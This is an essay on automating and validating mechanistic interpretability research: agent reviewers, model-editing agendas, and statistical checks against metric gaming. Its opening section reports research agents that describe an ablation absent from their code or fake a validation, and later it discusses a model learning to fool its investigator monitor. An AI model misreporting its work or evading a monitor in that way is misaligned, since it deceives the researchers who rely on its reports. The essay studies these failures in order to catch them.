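Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks the main difficulty has moved from running experiments to trusting them. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) calls the field "a dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and computing power, researchers can test many of the claims by intervening on the model, and good software tools already exist. General coding agents will look for a circuit if asked.

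However, the agents' write-ups aren't reliable. Tan describes an agent that reported an ablation study that wasn't in its code. Another "validated" its circuit with code that only checked whether a component was on the list of components it had been given. Someone who read only the report would have no reason to doubt either result.

Tan's answer is to build agents that review the work, and he argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless some of the evaluation is automated too. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, which Tan co-wrote, describe the resulting system, MechEvalAgent. It receives the plan, code, data and report of a study and works through checklists on three subjects:

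- *Coherence*: whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- *Reproducibility*: whether the code runs, and whether another agent that hasn't seen the report gets the same results.
- *Generalisability*: whether the findings hold for new inputs, a new model or a related task.

The team evaluated 30 studies. In ten, an agent repeated published research. In another ten, an agent explored an open question, such as which circuits respond to sarcasm. People wrote the remaining ten. More than 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The human studies also had code that didn't run.

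In one replication, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit and the full model. MechEvalAgent repeated the work and got a better result, 0.72, but the difference showed that the original agent had used only some of the examples.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the reviewers had found and reported 51 that they had not. Running the code was essential, because versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with the reviewers about 45% of the time on average.

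The 51 extra failures may include false positives, because MechEvalAgent reviewed each study three times and the team counted a failure if any run reported it. If a single run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, at least one of three independent runs would do so about 14% of the time. The three reviewers rated the agent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but all were authors of the paper, and each study had only one reviewer.

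The reviewing agent also needs supervision. During development, the team saw a risk that it would alter the files it was reviewing, so they restricted its access. Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate this kind of agent. Generalisability is the hardest part, because human reviewers disagree about whether a method, a mechanism or only a broad idea should carry over to a new case.

### Letting the agent correct the model

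A more ambitious proposal is for agents to use their explanations to change the model. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 research agenda from Oxford, Barez imagines a doctor asking a medical model why it advised against surgery. An agent investigates the model and replies in medical terms. If the doctor objects that the model gave too much weight to the patient's age, the agent finds the components responsible, compares several ways of editing them, and makes the change permanent.

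The agenda divides this into eight research questions. They cover proposing hypotheses, locating components, testing the hypotheses, explaining the result to an expert, editing the model, verifying the edit, detecting hallucinations, and making sure the correction lasts. The agent's main job is to choose the right tool at each stage and learn from the outcome.

Barez argues that the field lacks systematic ground truth and that interventions can supply it. In his view, an explanation captured something real if it helps a doctor spot an error, and an agent located the right components if editing them fixes the problem. He proposes to test this on models with planted defects, including backdoors, biases and false facts, so that researchers know what the agent should find.

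Measuring whether experts catch more errors is a good idea, because a merely plausible explanation won't help them do so. The claim about edits is less secure, because an edit can succeed in the wrong place, as with the edited facts in GPT-2 XL.

Barez's example of a correction has a more serious problem, which is that the agent tests the correction with the same question it used as the training target. In the example, the doctor wants the medical model to ignore hair colour. A second model, the "investigator", reads the medical model's activations and answers questions about them. The agent changes the medical model's weights by gradient descent until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision. It then asks the investigator the same question on test cases to confirm that the correction worked.

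Even McGrath expects this design to fail, because the medical model can learn to fool the investigator, and the investigator would then confirm a correction that never happened. The agenda also includes testing the edited model's recommendations on varied patients and looking for substitutes, such as date of birth replacing age. Researchers should use those checks to judge whether the edit worked, and give the investigator's own answer very little weight.

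### Speed, and the people who have to check

The best argument for automation is that there is too much work for people to do. Even a single behaviour needs a new study for each model, since the published circuits for indirect-object sentences contain different heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Larger models have more components and more behaviours, and by the time people have explained one model, its developers may have replaced it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that most interpretability research studies models smaller than the most capable ones, and they consider scalable methods crucial for practical use. Agents can also do repetitive work that few researchers would, such as running 14 experiments on every head of a 64-head circuit and then repeating the whole study twice.

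The main argument against automating interpretability research with agents is that they can produce mistakes faster than people can find them. Human reviewers needed an average of 2.2 hours for each study in Bai and colleagues' test, so one person could check about 18 in a 40-hour week. Agents could easily produce more. A false explanation also does more harm if others build on it before anyone checks it.

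Supporters can reply that people make mistakes too, as the doubtful labels in the published circuits show, and that agents leave a complete record of their code and results. But the record helps only if somebody reads it, and a thousand agents built on the same language model may all make the same mistake, whereas human mistakes tend to differ between research groups.

Agent reviewers would solve the problem of speed, but a reviewer built on the same model as the researcher may miss the same errors. MechEvalAgent missed 20 of the 87 failures that people found, and nobody knows how many both missed. Planting errors in studies would give a better estimate of how many a reviewer misses, because the number planted would be known.

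Automation also makes it easier to optimise for a metric. A person can spend months producing one explanation of a circuit, while an agent can produce hundreds in a day and submit the one with the best score. A flaw in the metric that would rarely affect a single study could therefore determine which explanation is submitted.

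## Checking whether a score has been gamed

A high score alone can't show whether an agent, a search or a person adjusting settings has found a good explanation or a flaw in the metric. The checks below can help. The first has to be done before the optimisation, and the later ones generally take more work.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria and reserve a test | a standard that changes after the result; fitting to particular prompts | flaws that the reserved test shares with the score | prompts that the search can't use |
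| Plot the score against the reserved test | the point where more optimisation does harm | a score that was wrong from the start | one extra evaluation per checkpoint |
| Change the ablation, metric and prompts | results that depend on one setting | errors common to all the settings | a few evaluations, or up to 100 new searches |
| Compare with random circuits and an untrained network | scores that almost any circuit or network would get | a circuit that beats chance but is still wrong | about 100 evaluations and one more search |
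| Look for the worst inputs | rare failures hidden by an average | failures on inputs that nobody sampled | a thousand evaluations or more |
| Run the method where the circuit is known | a method that returns wrong circuits | differences between test models and natural ones | one search per model |

### Before and during the optimisation

Before searching for a circuit, researchers should write down which ablation and metric they will use to judge it, how large it may be, and what result would count as failure. They should also set a limit in advance on the number of search settings they will try, because the best of forty runs needs a higher score than a single run to be equally convincing.

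The reserved test should differ from the optimised score in more than its prompts. Testing on new prompts did not expose the false direction in GPT-2's MLP, but patching the whole MLP did. Khadka's validity checks, such as removing the circuit, also change more than the prompts.

With a reserved test, one can plot its score alongside the score being optimised as the optimisation proceeds. The standard example comes from work on reward models, networks that predict how much people will like an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers to score well on a small model and tracked how the large one scored them. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell.

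One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The large model's score then followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model normally writes, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, R peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. It is back to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

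An agent that writes n explanations and submits the best is also doing best-of-n sampling, so d can serve as the horizontal axis. For gradient descent, the axis can be the number of steps. Circuits may not follow the same formula, but the shape of the curve is still informative. If the reserved score falls while the optimised one rises, the extra optimisation is doing harm. If they rise together, either the explanation is improving or both scores have the same flaw. The usual plot in circuit research, of faithfulness against circuit size, can't show this. A larger circuit contains more of the model regardless of how much optimisation produced it, so circuit size has to stay fixed.

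### Changing the ablation, the metric and the prompts

Recomputing a score with another ablation or metric takes only a few more runs per prompt. Checking how much scores vary between prompts is also useful, because very high and very low scores can cancel out in the average.

New prompts can change the circuit itself as well as its score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average from a survey. They ran EAP and its variants on 100 datasets, each drawn at random, with repeats, from the original prompts. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 edges means about 72 shared edges.

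Some of this variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact causal effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. EAP's estimates often varied by more than their average, so the approximation adds a lot of noise.

Search settings mattered even more. On the year task with a small Llama model, Méloux and colleagues changed how EAP-IG averages over prompts and what it substitutes for removed values. The two circuits shared only 3 of 35 edges, but each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so that score doesn't distinguish them. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. An index of 0.8 corresponds to two circuits sharing about 89 of their 100 edges.

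Better edge scores can reduce the noise. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average slope of the metric. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose CEAP, which multiplies the slope at each step by the activation's change in that step, then adds the results. Suppose an activation moves from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second, and the slopes are 2 and 0. EAP-IG gives 1.0 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1. CEAP gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8, which is how much the metric changed. When they repeated the search on new samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, with comparable faithfulness.

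Rephrasing is a harder problem. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. Méloux and colleagues found much less variation under paraphrasing, with an average index of 0.80. But they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which may stay stable even if each template uses different edges. In OpenAI's weight-sparse models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so sparsity doesn't clearly solve the problem either.

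Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go beyond measuring stability and guarantee a limited form of it. They repeat a search 1,000 times, each time deleting every example with probability p. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. With 99.9% confidence, the same procedure would then make the same decision on any dataset within r edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and

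r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down.

With the paper's usual settings for images, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to just one example. Covering five would require p to be about 0.89, which leaves each run with only a ninth of the data. The method takes only about 2.4 times as much computation as one search, because the runs share most of it. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit used 13% of GPT-2 small's edges and the ordinary one used 30%, and both got every answer right.

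The image results need more caution. On one difficult set of photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that is right where the network is wrong describes the network poorly. Stability can't rule out this error, because a search that always returned the same wrong circuit would have a perfect Jaccard index.

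### Random circuits and hypothesis tests

A faithfulness of 0.95 means little unless we know what an arbitrary circuit of the same size would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned this comparison and several others into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher rejects if the data would be less than 5% likely under it.

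They tested six circuits. Two are from models made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known. The other four are from trained models and cover induction, docstrings, indirect objects and year spans.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Passes if the null is | Circuits from trained models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | the circuit outperforms the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | kept | none |
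| Independence | with the circuit removed, scores are unrelated to the full model's | kept | induction |
| Minimality | removing any edge matters more than removing most randomly added edges | kept | induction, perhaps docstrings |
| Sufficiency | the circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | rejected | all four |
| Partial necessity | removing the circuit does more harm than removing at most 90% of random ones | rejected | all four, or three with a stricter comparison |

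Both Tracr circuits passed the first three tests, which suggests that the tests can recognise a correct circuit. The docstring result is doubtful because the paper's main text reports a pass on minimality, while an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from the random ones. Removing about half of the year circuit's edges did not make it less faithful, and removing about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges had little effect.

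Passing one of the first three tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes whenever the data fail to rule out the null hypothesis. With few enough prompts, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens for equivalence and independence. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit beats the model, but not by how much. A circuit that was greatly overconfident on half the prompts and greatly underconfident on the rest could pass, while one that was always slightly worse than the model would fail.

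The sufficiency test directly compares a circuit with random circuits, which Shi and colleagues build from random paths between input and output. The indirect-object and year circuits did better than even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so their faithfulness isn't just due to their size.

With resample ablation, removing the indirect-object or year circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This effect disappeared with zero ablation. Damage alone is therefore a poor way to rank circuits, whether as a reward or as a check.

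Comparing a circuit with random circuits controls for its size, but not for a search powerful enough to find a high-scoring result in any network. To control for the search, one can run all of it again on a copy of the model with random weights. If the score is about as high, the search can reach that score without anything the model has learned. This has happened with both flexible alignment maps and automatic scores for autoencoder features.

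### Looking for the worst inputs

An average can also hide a small group of inputs on which the circuit fails completely. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such inputs in three published circuits. They took 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones for each task, tried every combination, and measured the KL divergence between the model and the circuit:

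| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year spans | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

On roughly one pair in a thousand, the indirect-object circuit exceeded 10.8, the highest divergence that uniform guessing could have.

The test is harsher than the original ones. Earlier datasets matched each clean sentence with a corrupted one that differed only in the names, but here the two could also differ in the place and the object. This may account for some of the high averages, but many of the worst failures follow a pattern. The indirect-object circuit often failed when the gift was a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit respond to romantic contexts. In seven of the ten worst docstring cases, the replaced signals came from the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter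 called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it.

The year circuit's worst cases are less worrying. They pair a late year such as 94, which few two-digit numbers can follow, with the corrupted year 01, which nearly any number can follow. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

Finding a rare failure takes many prompts. If a circuit fails on one prompt in a hundred, testing 299 random prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Bounding the circuit's error on all but the worst 1% of prompts takes more. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that it takes 1,049 independent samples to be 95% sure that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. They sampled prompts from fixed templates and did not search for damaging ones, whereas VPD's adversary searches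 for damaging masks. Their indirect-object dataset has only eight objects, so prompts outside it may cause worse failures.

Dividing by a small number can also produce extreme scores on single prompts. Many faithfulness scores divide the circuit's effect by the model's. If corrupting a prompt changes the model's answer by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit's relative error is 20, though the gap is just 0.20. On another prompt, the model's answer might change by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.40. The relative error is then only 0.5, but the gap is twice as large.

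Wu and colleagues found this pattern in real circuits. The worst relative errors occurred where the model's own effect was close to zero, while the absolute gap tended to grow with the effect. They conclude that most of the extreme variation between prompts is harmless. Near-zero effects probably explain many of the extreme percentages Miller and colleagues saw, but they don't explain the failures with kisses and necklaces, because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did not divide by the model's effect.

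### Models with a known circuit

One can test a search method, rather than a single circuit, by running it on models whose circuits are known. Tracr compiles such models, but most of their weights and activations are exactly zero, and no two features share the same space. Natural models lack these properties, so a method that does well on compiled models may be relying on them.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used gradient descent to make more natural models with planted circuits. They start from a known circuit, usually one compiled by Tracr, and assign each of its parts to a head or an MLP in a new transformer. Training then imposes three requirements:

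1. The transformer gives the right answers.
2. When an assigned component receives its value from another input, the output changes as it would in the known circuit.
3. When any other component receives its value from another input, the output stays the same.

An earlier method lacked the third requirement, and unassigned components sometimes affected the output. The benchmark has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified indirect-object circuit. Training each model usually took one to eight hours on a single processor.

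The planted models resemble ordinarily trained models more closely than compiled models do, both in their weights and in how they respond to a circuit search. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at different thresholds, ablated the components it rejected, and measured accuracy. The planted models' accuracy correlated better with that of ordinarily trained models than the compiled models' did.

In tests on 16 of the models, ACDC was clearly better than a learned mask over nodes, EAP-IG was strongly competitive with ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. Plain EAP had done better when tested against circuits found by hand, which are a less reliable standard but come from more realistic models.

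A method that fails on these planted circuits is hard to trust anywhere, but success on them may not carry over to a language model. Each model performs a single task and so has too few features to need superposition. The indirect-object model has only 6 layers of 4 heads, and it doesn't have to use them for thousands of other behaviours. The answer key also depends on which ablation is used, as it does for compiled models. The third requirement allows an unassigned component to add a constant to the output, so zero ablation could make that component look important.

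Planted circuits can also test the other checks. One could replace a tenth of the edges in a true circuit with wrong ones and see whether the random-circuit comparison or a second ablation detects the change.

### A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.95

Suppose a small model has 1,000 edges, and a search finds a circuit of 400 edges for some behaviour. The search maximised f = 1 − KL/KL_cut, using resampling from matched corrupted prompts. Before starting, the researcher reserved mean ablation as a test and set 0.85 as the lowest acceptable score on it. The (invented) results are:

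| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Optimised score | f = 0.95 |
| New prompts, same ablation | f = 0.94 |
| Mean ablation | f = 0.60 |
| 100 random circuits, resampling | average f = 0.91; the circuit beats 91 |
| 100 random circuits, mean ablation | average f = 0.55; the circuit beats 93 |
| Repeated searches on resampled prompts | average Jaccard index 0.35 |

New prompts hardly change the score, so the circuit has not merely memorised the original ones. The fall to 0.60 is not enough to prove gaming, because f also depends on KL_cut. Suppose that switching from resampling to mean ablation raises KL from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers KL_cut from 2.0 to 0.50. The circuit's error has doubled, but most of the fall comes from the smaller KL_cut, since f would be 0.90 if KL_cut had stayed at 2.0. A smaller KL_cut is plausible because resampling every edge makes the model put high probability on another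 prompt's answer, while mean-ablating every edge may only spread the probability over many answers.

How the scores change during the search is better evidence. Suppose that after 200 steps the search had a 400-edge circuit with f = 0.90 under resampling and 0.66 under mean ablation, and that after 1,000 steps these scores were 0.95 and 0.60. The last 800 steps raised the optimised score but lowered the score on the reserved test. KL_cut doesn't depend on the circuit, so it can't explain this change.

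The comparison with random circuits is even more damaging. In the sufficiency test, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of 100 random ones before we can reject the null hypothesis. A circuit that truly beats 90% of random circuits would beat 91 or more out of 100 about 45% of the time, so this result is unremarkable. The repeated searches also agree only slightly more than random sets of edges would. Two random sets of 400 edges out of 1,000 share about 160, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.25.

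The researcher can conclude that these 400 edges nearly reproduce the model's output when matched prompts supply everything else, but this is unimportant because a typical set of 400 edges does almost as well. The evidence doesn't support the claim that these particular edges produce the behaviour, and the circuit fails the test the researcher set in advance. The model may still have a small circuit for the behaviour, hidden among many edges that do nothing. A sensible next step would be to repeat the search with a limit of perhaps 40 edges, because random circuits that small should do badly.

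### When the check becomes a target

If the researcher in this example adjusts the search until mean ablation also gives 0.85, the circuit might improve, but mean ablation would then be part of the objective, and a good score on it would no longer be independent evidence. The same problem can arise if the researcher leaves the search unchanged but runs it many times and publishes only the circuit that passes.

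A worthless circuit can pass a test by luck. If each of 20 such circuits has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Shi and colleagues warn that people could misuse their tests in this way. One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, a circuit would have to beat 98 of the 100 random circuits instead of 96. This works only if researchers count every attempt, including abandoned ones.

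Even careful work can involve some selection of results. Anani and colleagues tuned the deletion rate and the threshold for each language task and reported the best configuration, so the reported savings in edges may be somewhat overstated.

Scoring circuits on new prompts can correct for luck, but not for a flaw in the test itself. If mean ablation always misses a certain kind of error, selecting circuits by their mean-ablation scores will favour those with that error, and new prompts will give the same misleading result. Detecting the error then requires a different kind of test.

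Benchmarks face this problem on a larger scale because many teams use the same score to select methods. If 20 methods are equally good and their scores have noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner's score will be about 0.037 above its true level on average. A benchmark should therefore publish the uncertainty of its scores and limit the number of submissions. Private prompts like those of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark don't stop teams from adapting to a fixed ablation and metric, so the organisers could also score the final entries with an unannounced ablation.

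Benchmarks with planted circuits are especially easy to replace. The InterpBench models and their answers are public, so developers can tune a method to them, knowingly or not. But a new model usually takes only a few hours to train, so organisers could train a set with new circuits for each round, after entries close.
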